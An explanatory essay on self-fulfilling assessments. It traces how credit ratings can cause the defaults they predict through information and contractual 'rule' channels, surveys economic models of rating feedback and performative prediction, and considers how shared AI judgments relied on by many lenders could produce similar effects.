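# Self-fulfilling assessments when many actors rely on the same AI judgment

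## What a self-fulfilling assessment is, and how credit ratings became one

A self-fulfilling assessment is a judgment that comes true because people act on it. The best-documented cases involve credit ratings, the grades that specialised companies give to borrowers. In May 2015 Moody's Investors Service, one of the three companies that dominate the business, lowered Chicago's rating to a grade that investors call junk. The downgrade covered $8.1 billion of the city's debt (Pierog, 2015, *Moody's drops Chicago's credit rating to 'junk'*, Reuters). Moody's analysts cited $20 billion of unfunded pension promises, according to The Bond Buyer's *Chicago's Credit Fall Sparks Market Debate*. But Chicago had also signed loans, letters of credit and other contracts with rating triggers, which are clauses that change a borrower's obligations when its rating falls to a stated level. According to Moody's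 announcement, reprinted by the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax (2015), the city's counterparties could now demand up to $2.2 billion immediately. Moody's also listed those possible demands among the reasons for its negative outlook, a warning that the rating might fall again.

The banks held off asking for the money because they expected Chicago to refinance the debt by selling $806 million of new securities, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. By then, the city's most heavily traded bond had recovered nearly all of its losses. But similar clauses helped push Jefferson County, Alabama, into bankruptcy when it could not refinance. So a trigger can make a downgrade self-fulfilling, depending on what the lenders do next.

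The American sociologist Robert Merton named the pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an invented bank in 1932, the Last National, which is solvent and holds much of its money in a form it can pay out quickly. When a rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw, the queue frightens other depositors, and in two days the bank has failed. Merton defined the prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that provokes the behaviour which makes it true. He contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect the comet. He was also troubled that whoever spread the rumour could cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start, which he called a "reign of error".

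The word "false" is awkward for credit ratings because few borrowers are certain to repay or certain to default. A downgrade might raise a shaky company's chance of default from one in five to one in two, and nobody could say on the day that the downgrade was false. A looser definition fits better, in which an assessment is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people act on it and would otherwise have been wrong or less accurate.

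Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a survey chapter for sociologists, handles the same difficulty with a counterfactual test. A belief helped to produce an outcome if changing the belief, and nothing else, would have changed the outcome. Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved must mistake their own effect for a fact about the world. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know they keep left because other drivers do. The condition fits rumours better than credit markets, because a lender can know that a borrower is sound and still pull out if it expects the other lenders to pull out first.

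A forecast that is accurate but does not help cause the outcome fails Biggs's first test. Suppose a firm with collapsing sales loses its good rating in March and defaults in June. The agency may only have noticed the trouble early, in which case the firm would have defaulted without the downgrade. An observer would see the same sequence if the downgrade had contributed to the default, so the effect is hard to measure. Biggs describes how economic historians approach this problem for bank failures. They try to predict each failure from the bank's earlier accounts and from economic shocks, and treat the failures they cannot explain as possible panics. This method finds panics only by elimination, so a failure caused by a weakness the accounts missed will look like a panic.

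People also confuse self-fulfilling assessments with widely shared errors that don't make themselves true. Before 2007, the rating agencies gave high grades to securities backed by household mortgages. Soroushian (2016) writes in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, a brief from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, that by early 2007 it was clear that far more households would default than the agencies' models had allowed for. Investors' faith in the grades probably made mortgages easier to get for a while, but it could not make households repay them. A shared error of this kind may do enormous damage, but events eventually expose it, whereas they seem to confirm a self-fulfilling assessment.

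### Ratings and the three agencies

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of a borrower's ability to pay what it owes. Agencies rate companies, cities and countries, as well as individual bonds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Updated Investor Bulletin* describes ratings as a relative ranking, in which a borrower with a high grade is less likely to default than one with a low grade. A rating is not a guarantee, and it does not take a bond's price into account.

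Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the other two big agencies, use grades that run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D, for a borrower already in default, with pluses and minuses for the finer steps. Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba and so on, and uses numbers for the finer steps. The most important division is between bonds rated BBB- or Baa3 and above, which are investment grade, and those rated lower, which are called "speculative", "high-yield" or "junk", according to the broker Fidelity. Chicago's new grade, Ba1, was one step below investment grade.

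The difference in default risk between investment grade and speculative grade is smaller than it sounds. At the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing *Rating the Raters* (2002), John Diaz, a managing director at Moody's, estimated from memory that 16 to 20 percent of borrowers rated Ba, the category just below investment grade, default within ten years. Default risk rises gradually from grade to grade, but the terms of many contracts and rules change abruptly at the investment-grade boundary.

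The agencies are private firms paid by the borrowers they rate. In his written statement to the same hearing, *Testimony of John Diaz*, Diaz (2002) said that over 85 percent of Moody's revenue came from the issuers it rated. Among all agencies registered with the SEC, S&P had about half of the ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, Moody's nearly a third and Fitch an eighth, for a total of 94 percent (SEC, 2025). Excluding government bonds, many of which are small municipal issues, the three had about 79 percent.

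Thousands of lenders came to rely on ratings from a few agencies, partly for convenience and partly because of the law. An investor with a few hundred bonds cannot study every borrower, and the agencies sometimes see confidential figures that investors do not. John Moody began publishing ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, and by 1924, according to Diaz, his firm was rating nearly every bond in the United States. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings in its rule on how much capital securities firms must hold, and it accepted only ratings from agencies that its staff had recognised. Other regulators followed. In 2002 the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, cited hundreds of laws and regulations that required ratings, some of them about highway projects and student aid. The SEC had by then recognised seven agencies, but mergers had reduced them to three.

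The economist Lawrence White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that by requiring financial institutions to use the agencies' judgments, regulators pushed the three agencies to the centre of the bond market and made it nearly certain that their mistakes would be serious. Soroushian quotes Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, who complained in 1995 that borrowers were no longer paying for credibility with investors but for "a license from a government". But regulation cannot fully explain the agencies' influence. Moody's had covered almost the entire American bond market half a century before the 1975 rule, when investors used its grades because they found them useful.

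### Two channels

These two reasons for relying on ratings correspond to two ways a rating can affect what happens to a borrower. The information channel is the effect an assessment has because people believe it and change their decisions. Lieberman recalled a Wall Street analyst who had recommended shares of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. No rule required the analyst to rely on ratings, but he told the committee that the agencies' confidence had supported his advice, since they had seen inside information and he had not.

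The rule channel is the effect an assessment has because a contract, a regulation or a program refers to it, whether or not anyone believes the assessment. In 2002, American money market funds, which invest savers' money in short-term debt, could hold only securities with one of the two highest ratings. Fund managers had to follow this rule even when they thought a rating was wrong.

Capital requirements also work through this channel. They set the minimum amount of its own funds that a bank or insurer must hold against an asset, so that its owners absorb losses before its depositors or policyholders do. Riskier assets require more capital. If a rule requires $8 against a $100 bond with a 100 percent risk weight, the same amount of a bond with a 20 percent weight requires only $1.60. Where the rule bases the weight on the rating, a downgrade can multiply the required capital overnight, and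 the holder must find more capital or sell.

A fire sale happens when many holders are forced to sell at once and get less than the asset would otherwise fetch. The low prices then cause losses for holders who have not sold, some of whom must then sell too. Soroushian reports that the agencies' mass downgrades of mortgage securities from July 2007 set off fire sales. Household defaults had already shown that the original high ratings were wrong, and the new low ratings then helped push down the securities' prices. Congress later told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, and they have rewritten most of those rules.

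Rules differ in how much room they leave for judgment. Chicago's contracts gave the banks a right, and people at the banks decided not to use it. A fund whose own policy forbids junk bonds has less latitude, though its trustees might grant an exception. Hard-wired reliance leaves no room for judgment, because a law, contract or program makes the action follow automatically from the assessment, and no one can choose to hold back as Chicago's banks did.

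Jonathan Macey, then a law professor at Cornell, told the 2002 hearing that downgrades had become "self-fulfilling prophecies". He blamed contracts with repayment clauses that a downgrade sets off, and regulations that make a downgraded bond worth less than an identical bond that kept its grade. He thought the information in a downgrade mattered little, because market prices had usually absorbed the bad news before an agency acted. The analyst in Lieberman's story is a single counterexample.

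In practice both channels can operate at once, as they seem to have done at South Africa's Land Bank, a state-owned lender to farmers. In January 2020 Moody's lowered its rating from Baa3 to Ba1, which is below investment grade. Moody's lowered the bank again, along with every other state-owned company, after downgrading the country in March, according to AFGRI's *What the Land Bank’s potential event of default means for UNIGRO*, an agricultural company's notice to its customers. By the bank's own account, quoted in Daily Maverick, some lenders then withdrew, and others renewed less of their lending because their investment policies limited how much they could place with a borrower of that grade. In late April the bank missed payments, and Engineering News' *Land Bank confirms default it has been trying to avoid* (2020) reported that this put it in default on other bonds too, through clauses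 that treat one default as a default on all. By June, Fin24 (2020) reported, Moody's had cut the rating to B3, citing the bank's delay in putting the defaults right.

Economists call such a sequence a downgrade spiral, in which a downgrade worsens the borrower's finances and the worse finances justify another downgrade. The second group of lenders at the Land Bank clearly acted through the rule channel. The first group may have believed Moody's or may have had clauses of their own, but the bank did not say. The sequence also does not prove that the bank would have survived with its old rating. The January downgrade may have been a fair assessment of a weak lender, and the pandemic was shutting down the economy in the same weeks that the bank lost funding.

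### When an AI judgment is shared

An AI model's opinion can also work through either channel. A shared assessment is one judgment, or the near-identical judgments of a few similar models, on which many actors base decisions at about the same time. An AI judgment can become one in several ways. Many people may ask one model the same question, as when a thousand company treasurers ask whether a certain regional bank is safe and each moves a deposit based on the answer. Or they may ask different models and get much the same answer, because the makers trained them on similar text by similar methods. Rating agencies, by contrast, do not always agree. The Bond Buyer reported that their split over Chicago started an argument about whether the city deserved a junk rating at all. Such an argument at least gives lenders a reason to look for themselves. A vendor may also build one model's score into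 software that many firms license, and staff at each firm may not know that their competitors see the same score. If the software also refuses loans when the score is low, the firms have automated their reliance on it, perhaps without ever discussing it.

Moody's announces a downgrade to everyone at once, and every lender knows that the others have seen it, whereas the treasurers get the AI's answers privately. This may make a run less likely, since no public signal prompts them to withdraw before the others do. It may also make a run harder to recognise, because each treasurer who sees deposits leaving will mistake this for independent confirmation of the model's answer. Biggs requires this kind of misunderstanding for a self-fulfilling prophecy, though credit markets can produce one without it.

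The effect of a credit rating or an AI judgment can come from many actors sharing the same opinion, or from contracts and rules that tie actions to it. The remedy depends on how much each contributes. If most of the harm comes from the ties, lenders and regulators can keep the opinion and rewrite the clauses, rules and programs that refer to it. If it comes from the sharing, rewriting them will do little, and actors need a second opinion that is actually different. Credit ratings may help separate the two effects, because investors have shared them for about a century, while lawyers and legislators have tied actions to them in some places and periods and untied them in others.

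## Models of ratings that change the borrower they rate

The accuracy of a credit rating can depend on whether the agency gives it. Suppose a firm will earn between 50 and 150 next year, with every amount in that range equally likely. It will default if it earns less than it owes its lenders at the end of the year. Under its loan contract, it owes 60 if its rating is high and 90 if its rating is low. The agency gives a high rating only to firms whose chance of default is under 20 percent.

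If the agency rates the firm high, the firm owes 60 and defaults only if it earns between 50 and 60. That is a tenth of the range, so the chance of default is 10 percent and the high rating is accurate. If the agency rates the firm low, the firm owes 90, its chance of default is 40 percent, and the low rating is accurate. The firm's business is the same in both cases. If the lenders had agreed on a fixed payment of 65, the chance of default would be 15 percent whatever the agency announced, and only the high rating would be accurate.

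The firm with the rating-linked loan has what economists call multiple equilibria, meaning that two or more outcomes are each stable once people expect them. Many firms have only one. A stronger firm that earns between 75 and 175 has only a 15 percent chance of default even when it owes 90, so a low rating would be wrong. A weaker firm that earns between 35 and 135 has a 25 percent chance of default even when it owes 60, so a high rating would be wrong. Either rating can come true only for firms in between, whose lowest possible earnings are above 40 and no more than 70. South Africa's Land Bank may have been one of these firms, or it may already have been too weak for a high rating to save it.

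### Ten lenders and one opinion

Without the agency, the firm has ten lenders who each form a view of it. The firm owes 60 if they all think it strong, and each lender who thinks it weak adds 3 to the payment. If three lenders think it weak, it owes 69 and its chance of default is 19 percent, so they are wrong. If four do, it owes 72 and its chance of default is 22 percent, so they are right. Four lenders who mistakenly think the firm weak are therefore enough to make it weak. If all ten think it weak, it owes 90, as it did with a low rating.

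Suppose each lender has a 10 percent chance of mistaking this firm for a weak one. If the ten lenders err independently, the chance that four or more make this mistake is about 1.3 percent. If they all rely on a single source with the same error rate, the chance is 10 percent. Sharing the source makes a self-fulfilling mistake nearly eight times as likely, though each lender is as accurate as before. The chance is still about 10 percent if only four lenders share the source and the other six judge independently.

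In this example, the average number of defaults is the same whether or not lenders share a source. One lender in ten is mistaken on average in either case, so the average payment is 63, the average chance of default is 13 percent, and about 130 of 1,000 such firms would default. When lenders judge independently, their mistakes add a little risk to many firms. When they share a source, 100 firms have a 40 percent chance of default and the other 900 have a 10 percent chance. The 100 misjudged firms default about as often as weak firms would, so the source appears to have judged them correctly.

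The total number of defaults changes if the payment jumps. Suppose the firm owes 60 until four lenders doubt it and 90 after that, as it might under a clause that lets worried lenders act together. Independent lenders would then cause about 104 defaults per 1,000 firms, and lenders with a shared source would still cause about 130.

These results assume that the lenders decide at the same moment, without seeing one another's views, that each has the same weight, and that the firm cannot cut its costs or borrow elsewhere. Real lenders might notice that they are alone in their doubts and reconsider, or notice that others are leaving and join them. The results also depend on the size of the penalty. If each doubter added less than 1 to the payment, even ten of them could not make the mistaken judgment come true.

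### A borrower and an agency that respond to each other

Nobody in the example makes a choice after the lenders have formed their opinions. In *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2013), the borrower and the agency respond to each other over time.

The firm in Manso's model has a cash flow that varies at random and debt that carries a higher interest rate when its credit rating is lower. Such loans are common. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, put the market for loans whose interest depends only on ratings at $900 billion. They reproduce the terms of a $2.25 billion credit line that Walt Disney arranged in 2005, which set interest at 0.115 percentage points above a benchmark rate if S&P rated Disney AA- or better, 0.13 points above at A or A+, and 0.30 points above at BBB- or worse. Manso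 points out that a firm without such a contract may be in a similar position if it has to keep renewing short-term loans, because lenders will charge it more after a downgrade.

The firm's owners decide when to stop paying. If the cash flow does not cover the interest, they can make up the difference themselves in the hope that business recovers. They choose the date of default that gives them the highest expected value of

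(cash flow − after-tax interest at the current rating), added up over time until default, with later amounts discounted.

The owners do best to default the first time cash flow falls to a certain level. When interest is higher, keeping the firm going costs more, so they set this level higher and default sooner.

The agency wants only to be accurate. Each of its grades stands for a range of default probabilities over a fixed period, and it must work out how much cash flow a firm needs for each grade. That amount depends on when the owners would default. If they would default sooner, a firm with the same cash flow is more likely to default within the period, so the agency must require more cash flow for the same grade.

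The agency's and the owners' choices therefore reinforce each other. A stricter agency gives lower ratings, which raise the firm's interest payments and lead the owners to default sooner, and this justifies the stricter ratings. A more lenient agency sets off the opposite sequence, and its ratings are equally justified. Manso proves that there is always at least one equilibrium, where neither side wants to change. When there are several, he calls the most lenient the soft-rating-agency equilibrium and the strictest the tough-rating-agency equilibrium. In the soft one the firm has higher ratings, pays less interest and defaults later. The agency is accurate in both, but the soft one is better for everyone taken together, solely because the firm's eventual bankruptcy is likely to destroy less value.

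The soft equilibrium can be found by starting with the most lenient agency possible, working out the owners' best response, then the agency's best response to that, and repeating until nothing changes. Starting with the strictest agency possible leads to the tough equilibrium. If the two searches end at the same point, only one rating policy is accurate. This always happens when the interest is fixed, as with the payment of 65 above.

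There can be a single equilibrium even when a firm's interest depends on its rating. Manso finds only one in a standard model of cash flow, where a shock today shifts all later expected cash flow in the same proportion. He finds several when cash flow tends to return to a long-run average. A firm in a slump can then expect a recovery, and its interest bill may determine whether the owners wait for it. In his model, two opposite ratings can both be accurate only if interest depends on the rating, but that dependence does not guarantee it.

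His numerical example has two grades, separated at a 20 percent chance of default. The firm's cash flow averages 1 in the long run, and its after-tax interest is 0.75 with the high rating and 1.3 with the low one. Bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the firm's value. The present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10 percent of the value of the firm's assets in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one.

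That large difference comes from a large penalty. The low rating raises the firm's interest by almost three-quarters, to more than the firm earns in an average year. Falling from the top of Disney's scale to the bottom would have cost the company about $4 million a year on a fully drawn loan of $2.25 billion. A scale like Disney's could hardly make a sound company fail, but a clause that lets lenders demand all their money at once, like those in Chicago's contracts, could impose a penalty as large as the one Manso assumes.

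His model also explains how a small piece of bad news can lead to a downgrade of several grades. Suppose the invented firm from the start of this section has lowest possible earnings of 41. With a high rating it owes 60, and its chance of default is 19 percent, just low enough for that rating. If its lowest possible earnings slip to 39, the chance rises to 21 percent, and the agency has to rate it low. The firm then owes 90, and its chance of default is 51 percent. The drop in earnings adds two percentage points to the chance of default, and the higher payment adds the other thirty. In Manso's version, a slight change in business conditions or interest rates can remove the soft equilibrium, and the firm drops to the tough one or defaults at once. Standard & Poor's had already called such a sequence a "credit cliff".

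### What decides which rating it is

When two ratings would both be accurate, an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either. Manso suggests that the choice might then depend on public pressure, or on something unrelated to the borrower. Some evidence suggests that agencies' moods affect their ratings. Wang and Weitzner (2024) measured agencies' optimism by comparing their forecasts of the extra interest that risky borrowers pay with other forecasts. More optimistic agencies gave higher ratings, although their forecasts did not predict what happened, and firms then borrowed and invested more. The agencies also became more optimistic when their chief economists' own property rose in value.

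An agency might also overlook its own influence. Days after Enron's collapse in December 2001, S&P explained why it usually left rating triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso objects that this makes ratings inaccurate, because two otherwise identical firms will default at different times if only one of them has triggers. S&P republished the report in 2004 with a correction accepting that a rating could reflect triggers but noting that the circularity still raised questions. In the invented example, an agency that looked only at what the firm currently owed would confirm its last rating, because it would see a 10 percent risk if it had rated the firm high and a 40 percent risk if it had rated the same firm low.

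Moody's took a different approach in 2002, announcing that it would ask borrowers to disclose their triggers and test whether they could survive if the triggers went off. Manso thinks such tests could do harm. For some firms, either a high or a low rating would prove accurate once given. Such a firm may fail the test because it would default under the low rating, even though it would deserve the high rating if it received it. An agency that downgraded every firm that failed would therefore cause some defaults that a high rating would have prevented.

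His objection is convincing when the agency alone controls the firm's interest bill, but weaker when other people can set off the penalty. If there is some chance that lenders will lose confidence for their own reasons, the risk of default lies between 10 and 40 percent. In the invented example, the high rating stops being accurate once that chance reaches one in three. A lender would still want to know that a firm had failed the test, because failing shows that the firm depends on its rating.

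Manso proposes giving the agency a small interest in the borrower's survival, through a small fee that the borrower pays for as long as it stays in business. An agency that cares about accuracy first and fees second would then choose the soft equilibrium whenever both equilibria were accurate. He thinks the industry already works much like this, because an agency's reputation matters much more to it than the fees from any one client. This is an unusual defence of charging borrowers for ratings, which critics regard as the agencies' main conflict of interest.

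The evidence suggests that fees do more than influence which equilibrium agencies choose. In Manso's model, raising the interest a firm would pay makes an accurate agency stricter with it, since the extra interest brings default closer. Herpfer and Maturana found the opposite. When a downgrade would cost a borrower more, agencies were 26 percent less likely to downgrade it for each standard deviation of cost, and slower when they did. The effect was strongest for clients likely to be most profitable. Among firms with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default by a standard measure, whereas ratings would have stayed accurate if agencies had only been choosing the soft equilibrium.

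### Two agencies

If one agency can push a firm into the worse outcome, a second may offer some protection. Manso finds that this depends on how the loan contract combines their ratings. He assumes each agency wants to be more accurate than the other. The table applies his question to the invented firm when one agency rates it high and the other low.

| Rating that the contract follows | Payment | Chance of default | Agency that is right |
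|---|---|---|---|
| The lower | 90 | 40% | The one that rated it low |
| The average | 75 | 25% | The one that rated it low |
| The higher | 60 | 10% | The one that rated it high |

If the contract follows the lower rating, an agency can make its rival wrong by downgrading first. Two agencies therefore cannot rely on each other to keep their ratings high, and only the tough equilibrium remains. If the contract follows the higher rating, an agency that downgrades alone changes nothing and is wrong, so only the soft equilibrium remains. For contracts that use an average, Manso proves only that immediate default is the sole equilibrium if one strict agency could cause it on its own.

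Manso reports that Wiemann read 50 randomly chosen bank loan contracts and found that 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. The result also depends on agencies ignoring each other's past conduct. Patient agencies that remembered it could keep to any of the equilibria, including the soft one.

The same reversal occurs with the ten lenders if the contract lets any one of them raise the payment to 90 by doubting the firm. The chance that at least one lender is mistaken about a sound firm is 65 percent if they judge independently and 10 percent if they share a source. Independent judgments protect the borrower when several lenders must agree before anything happens, but they put it at greater risk when one lender is enough. A bank that checks each applicant with several AI models and refuses anyone rejected by a single model has in effect chosen the contract that follows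 the lowest rating.

### Ratings that coordinate lenders

Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) argue in *Credit ratings as coordination mechanisms* that when two outcomes are possible, a rating that everyone follows may also lead them to the better one. Boot and Milbourn (2002) set out the model in detail in an earlier version with the same title. The owners in this model choose what to do with the money, whereas in Manso's model they choose only when to default.

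In an invented example, a firm needs to borrow 96 for a project. A safe project returns 142 for certain, while a risky one returns 150 four times out of five and otherwise nothing. The safe project returns more on average, but lenders cannot see which one a firm chooses, and they know that one firm in five has only the risky project. If lenders expect firms with both options to pick the safe project, they need a promised repayment of 100 to get back 96 on average. If they expect every firm to pick the risky one, they need 120.

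A firm that owes 100 chooses the safe project, because it keeps 42 from that project and an average of 40 from the risky one, which leaves it 50 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. If it owes 120, it chooses the risky project, because it keeps an average of 24 from that project and only 22 from the safe one. The risky project becomes more attractive because the lenders bear the loss when it fails. If lenders ask for 100 because they expect the safe choice, or 120 because they expect the risky one, the firm does what they expected.

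Suppose that some lenders, such as pension funds, may lend only to firms with a good rating, and take that rating as a sign that the firm will choose the safe project. If just over half of the money comes from them, the firm owes less than 110 even if everyone else is pessimistic, which makes the safe project its better choice. The other lenders can work this out, so they also expect the safe project, and the firm ends up owing 100. The good rating therefore leads the firm to choose the safe project, even though the agency in this model knows nothing that the lenders don't.

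The rating matters here only because some lenders have to follow it. In the terms of the previous section, the rule channel makes the rating credible, and other lenders then base their expectations on it. A reform that freed all lenders from following ratings might therefore remove something useful. But lenders' expectations can also cause the gambling they predict. If more than half of the money came from lenders who wrongly expected this firm to gamble, it would owe more than 110, and gambling would become its best choice. Boot and Milbourn avoid this possibility by assuming that the agency is "benevolent" and acts whenever it can help.

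Ratings also let an agency hold a firm to its promises. Before a downgrade, an agency often places a borrower on a public watch list and asks what it plans to do. If the firm promises to reduce its debts, for example, and does so, it keeps its rating. When Moody's downgraded KPN and France Telecom in 2000, it gave them 12 to 18 months to bring their debts into line with the new ratings. Agencies have since become more explicit about their conditions. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, studied more than 20,000 S&P reports from 2008 to 2020 and found that 75 percent stated financial ratios linked to a change of rating. A borrower that knows the threshold can act before a downgrade, which is hard to do when the assessment comes from an AI model whose users cannot say what would change it.

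A laboratory experiment supports the idea that ratings work by coordinating people. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, asked participants whether to lend to a computer-controlled firm. All of them received a rough private estimate of the firm's finances, and one group also saw a rating that the researchers had deliberately inflated. Participants lent more when the rating was good and less when it was bad. The ratings did not necessarily make their estimates of the firm's finances more accurate, but they strongly changed what participants expected the others to do. On balance, the ratings increased efficient investment.

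That favourable result depends on which firms the ratings help. In *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, Goldstein and Huang (2020) model an agency that gives too many high ratings. The resulting cheaper credit lets some firms that would otherwise have defaulted gamble on a risky project in the hope of surviving, and the economy can end up worse off than it would be without the agency. Manso similarly concedes that if owners in his model could choose their investments, the tough equilibrium might sometimes be better.

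### An agency that knows its own influence

The lenders in Manso's model make no judgments, since the contract sets what they charge. In *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises*, a manuscript by Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2016) that appeared in the International Economic Review in 2018, no contract refers to the rating, and lenders respond to it only as far as they find it informative.

The borrower is a government that must persuade creditors to renew short-term loans. A creditor who withdraws receives 1 immediately. A creditor who stays receives a larger sum later, or nothing if the government defaults. The government defaults if its reserves do not cover the withdrawals. It is safe if it could repay everyone and certain to default if its reserves are already gone. In between, the outcome depends on how many creditors withdraw. Each creditor has a rough private estimate of the reserves, as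 does the rating agency. The agency announces either a good or a bad rating and wants only to be right.

Credit conditions affect how likely repayment must be for creditors to stay. If the later payment is worth 1.25 to a creditor today, the creditor stays only if repayment is at least 80 percent likely. When creditors need cash urgently, they value later money less and demand a higher chance of repayment. Without a rating agency, if creditors demand an 80 percent chance, the government defaults when its reserves cover less than 80 percent of its debt.

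Holden and colleagues find that a rating agency lowers the risk of default when credit is easy and raises it when credit is tight. The difference comes from creditors who are close to changing their minds. When credit is tight, a creditor who is barely willing to stay must already have a fairly favourable estimate of the borrower, so a bad rating changes that estimate more than a good one does. Bad ratings therefore cause more withdrawals than good ratings prevent. When credit is easy, undecided creditors have unfavourable estimates, so good ratings have the larger effect.

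The agency knows that its ratings affect the borrower, and its wish to be right makes the effect stronger. When conditions are tight and it is unsure whether the government will default, it chooses the bad rating, because a bad rating helps to cause the default and so is more likely to come true. Its ratings will look too harsh in a crisis and too generous in a boom, although it has no bias and receives no fees.

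The model's equations give the size of the effect when creditors demand an 80 percent chance of repayment and both they and the agency may misjudge the reserves by up to three times the whole debt. The agency gives a bad rating when its estimate of the reserves is below about 84 percent of the debt. After a bad rating, the government defaults if its reserves are below about 88 percent of the debt, instead of 80 percent. The rating therefore determines whether a government defaults only if its reserves are between 80 and about 88 percent of the debt.

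These findings require very poor information, because otherwise the model no longer gives a single answer. They also assume that creditors update their beliefs by a simplified rule, although Holden and colleagues expect the result to hold without it. The easy-credit half of the result applies only when creditors would stay for less than an even chance of repayment, which in the model means that the later payment must be worth more than twice what a creditor gets by leaving. That could describe an investor who must sell at a heavy loss, but not a lender whose loan has just matured and who can take back the full amount. Such lenders are closer to the tight case, in which ratings add to the danger.

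In *An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (2014), an earlier version of their paper, Holden and colleagues openly disagree with Manso about fees. Creditors who know that an agency favours borrowers give little weight to its good ratings but take its bad ones very seriously, because even a friendly agency could not avoid giving a bad rating in those cases. Leniency therefore increases defaults, and an agency known to be harsh would reduce them.

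Much of this disagreement comes from the two channels. If a contract sets the payment at 60 for a high rating, the firm owes 60 even when everyone knows that the agency is lenient. Creditors who are free to decide will discount the rating. Leniency can thus protect borrowers where rules and contracts tie actions to the assessment, but may backfire where people merely consult it. The same should apply to a developer who adjusts an AI model to be slow to call a bank unsafe. The adjustment would work on software that acts on the score, but users who knew about it would take any warning the model did give as proof of serious trouble.

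The agency in the model by Holden and colleagues has influence even when its information is worse than a single creditor's, partly because a public rating limits what creditors can believe about one another. The model would overstate this influence for company treasurers who consult an AI privately, unless the treasurers assumed that their competitors were asking the same question. In their survey *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) warn of a danger that does not require a public signal. The whole system could be at risk if investors' sources of information used similar methods, even if there were many sources and no regulation referred to ratings.

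Better information does not remove the problem. Holden and colleagues consider an agency that knows the government's reserves exactly. Creditors then trust its rating so completely that, within the range of reserves where a government could either repay or default, the rating alone decides the outcome. The agency could set the cutoff between good and bad ratings anywhere in that range, and governments above it would repay while those below it would default. Its forecasts would always be correct, wherever it set the cutoff.

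## Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists have studied the same circularity in models that learn from past data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it forecasts. They give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant more because a model predicts default, and the higher charge makes default more likely. The agency in Manso's model works out how borrowers will react before it sets its grades. Makers of prediction models more often wait until the predictions go wrong and then retrain the model on newer data, and Perdomo and colleagues study the effects of that retraining.

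They write θ for the settings that determine a model's predictions, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that follows once people act on those predictions. For a weather forecast, D(θ) is the same whatever the model, because forecasts don't change the weather. When predictions are performative, each model produces its own outcomes. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the outcomes it produces:

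PR(θ) = average error of θ's predictions, measured on D(θ).

Invented figures make their simplest example easier to follow. A town has 1,000 businesses with irregular sales and 1,000 with steady sales. If the banks gave them all the same terms, 62 percent of the irregular businesses and 38 percent of the steady ones would fail within five years. But every bank sets its terms using the same AI model, which predicts a failure rate for each group. Each point of predicted risk above 50 percent brings harsher terms, which add a quarter of a point to the real failure rate. Each point below 50 brings easier terms, which subtract a quarter of a point. The figures for the steady businesses mirror those for the irregular ones, so we only need to follow the irregular ones.

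A model trained on the years before the banks used scores predicts that 62 percent will fail. The harsher terms add three points, and 65 percent fail. Retrained on those results, the model predicts 65 percent, and 65.75 percent fail. After a few more rounds it settles at 66 percent. At that level the terms add four points to the original 62, so the prediction is right. This model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would predict better on the outcomes it has produced.

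A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the outcomes it would produce. In the town, this model predicts 74 percent. The table gives the average squared error. The error is the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a survival.

| Model | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Average squared error |
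|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the banks used scores | 62% | 65% | 0.228 |
| Stable | 66% | 66% | 0.224 |
| Optimal | 74% | 68% | 0.221 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk by six points but still has the smallest error, because it pushes the failure rate further from 50 percent, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. It is optimal only in having the smallest error, and it is the worst of the three models for the irregular businesses, with 680 failures. Correspondingly fewer steady businesses fail, so the town has 1,000 failures under all three models, and the model only affects which businesses fail.

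Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges on a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the town, this means that a point of predicted risk adds less than a point of real risk. Otherwise each retraining would raise the prediction further, until it reached its maximum. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence on outcomes is weak, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that in general a stable model can be far from optimal. Credit contracts with rating triggers fit the assumption of weak responses badly, because a one-step downgrade can make the whole debt due.

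### Why the record looks right

Suppose that in a neighbouring town 66 percent of irregular businesses fail whatever terms the banks offer. A model that predicts 66 percent there is accurate but has no effect on the failure rate. Its record of predictions and outcomes is identical to the stable model's record in the original town, where the predictions cause four of the 66 percentage points. No accuracy test on these records can distinguish the two towns, however many years of data the banks collect.

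*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a model's own data are enough to certify it as stable, but certifying it as optimal requires knowing what outcomes every other model would have produced. Biggs's counterfactual test for a self-fulfilling prediction requires the same kind of knowledge. The town's banks could compare the current figure with the old 62 percent, but a recession might explain the difference. A better test would be to withhold the score from some banks chosen at random and compare their borrowers with everyone else's. That is hard to do with a credit rating, which the whole market sees at once.

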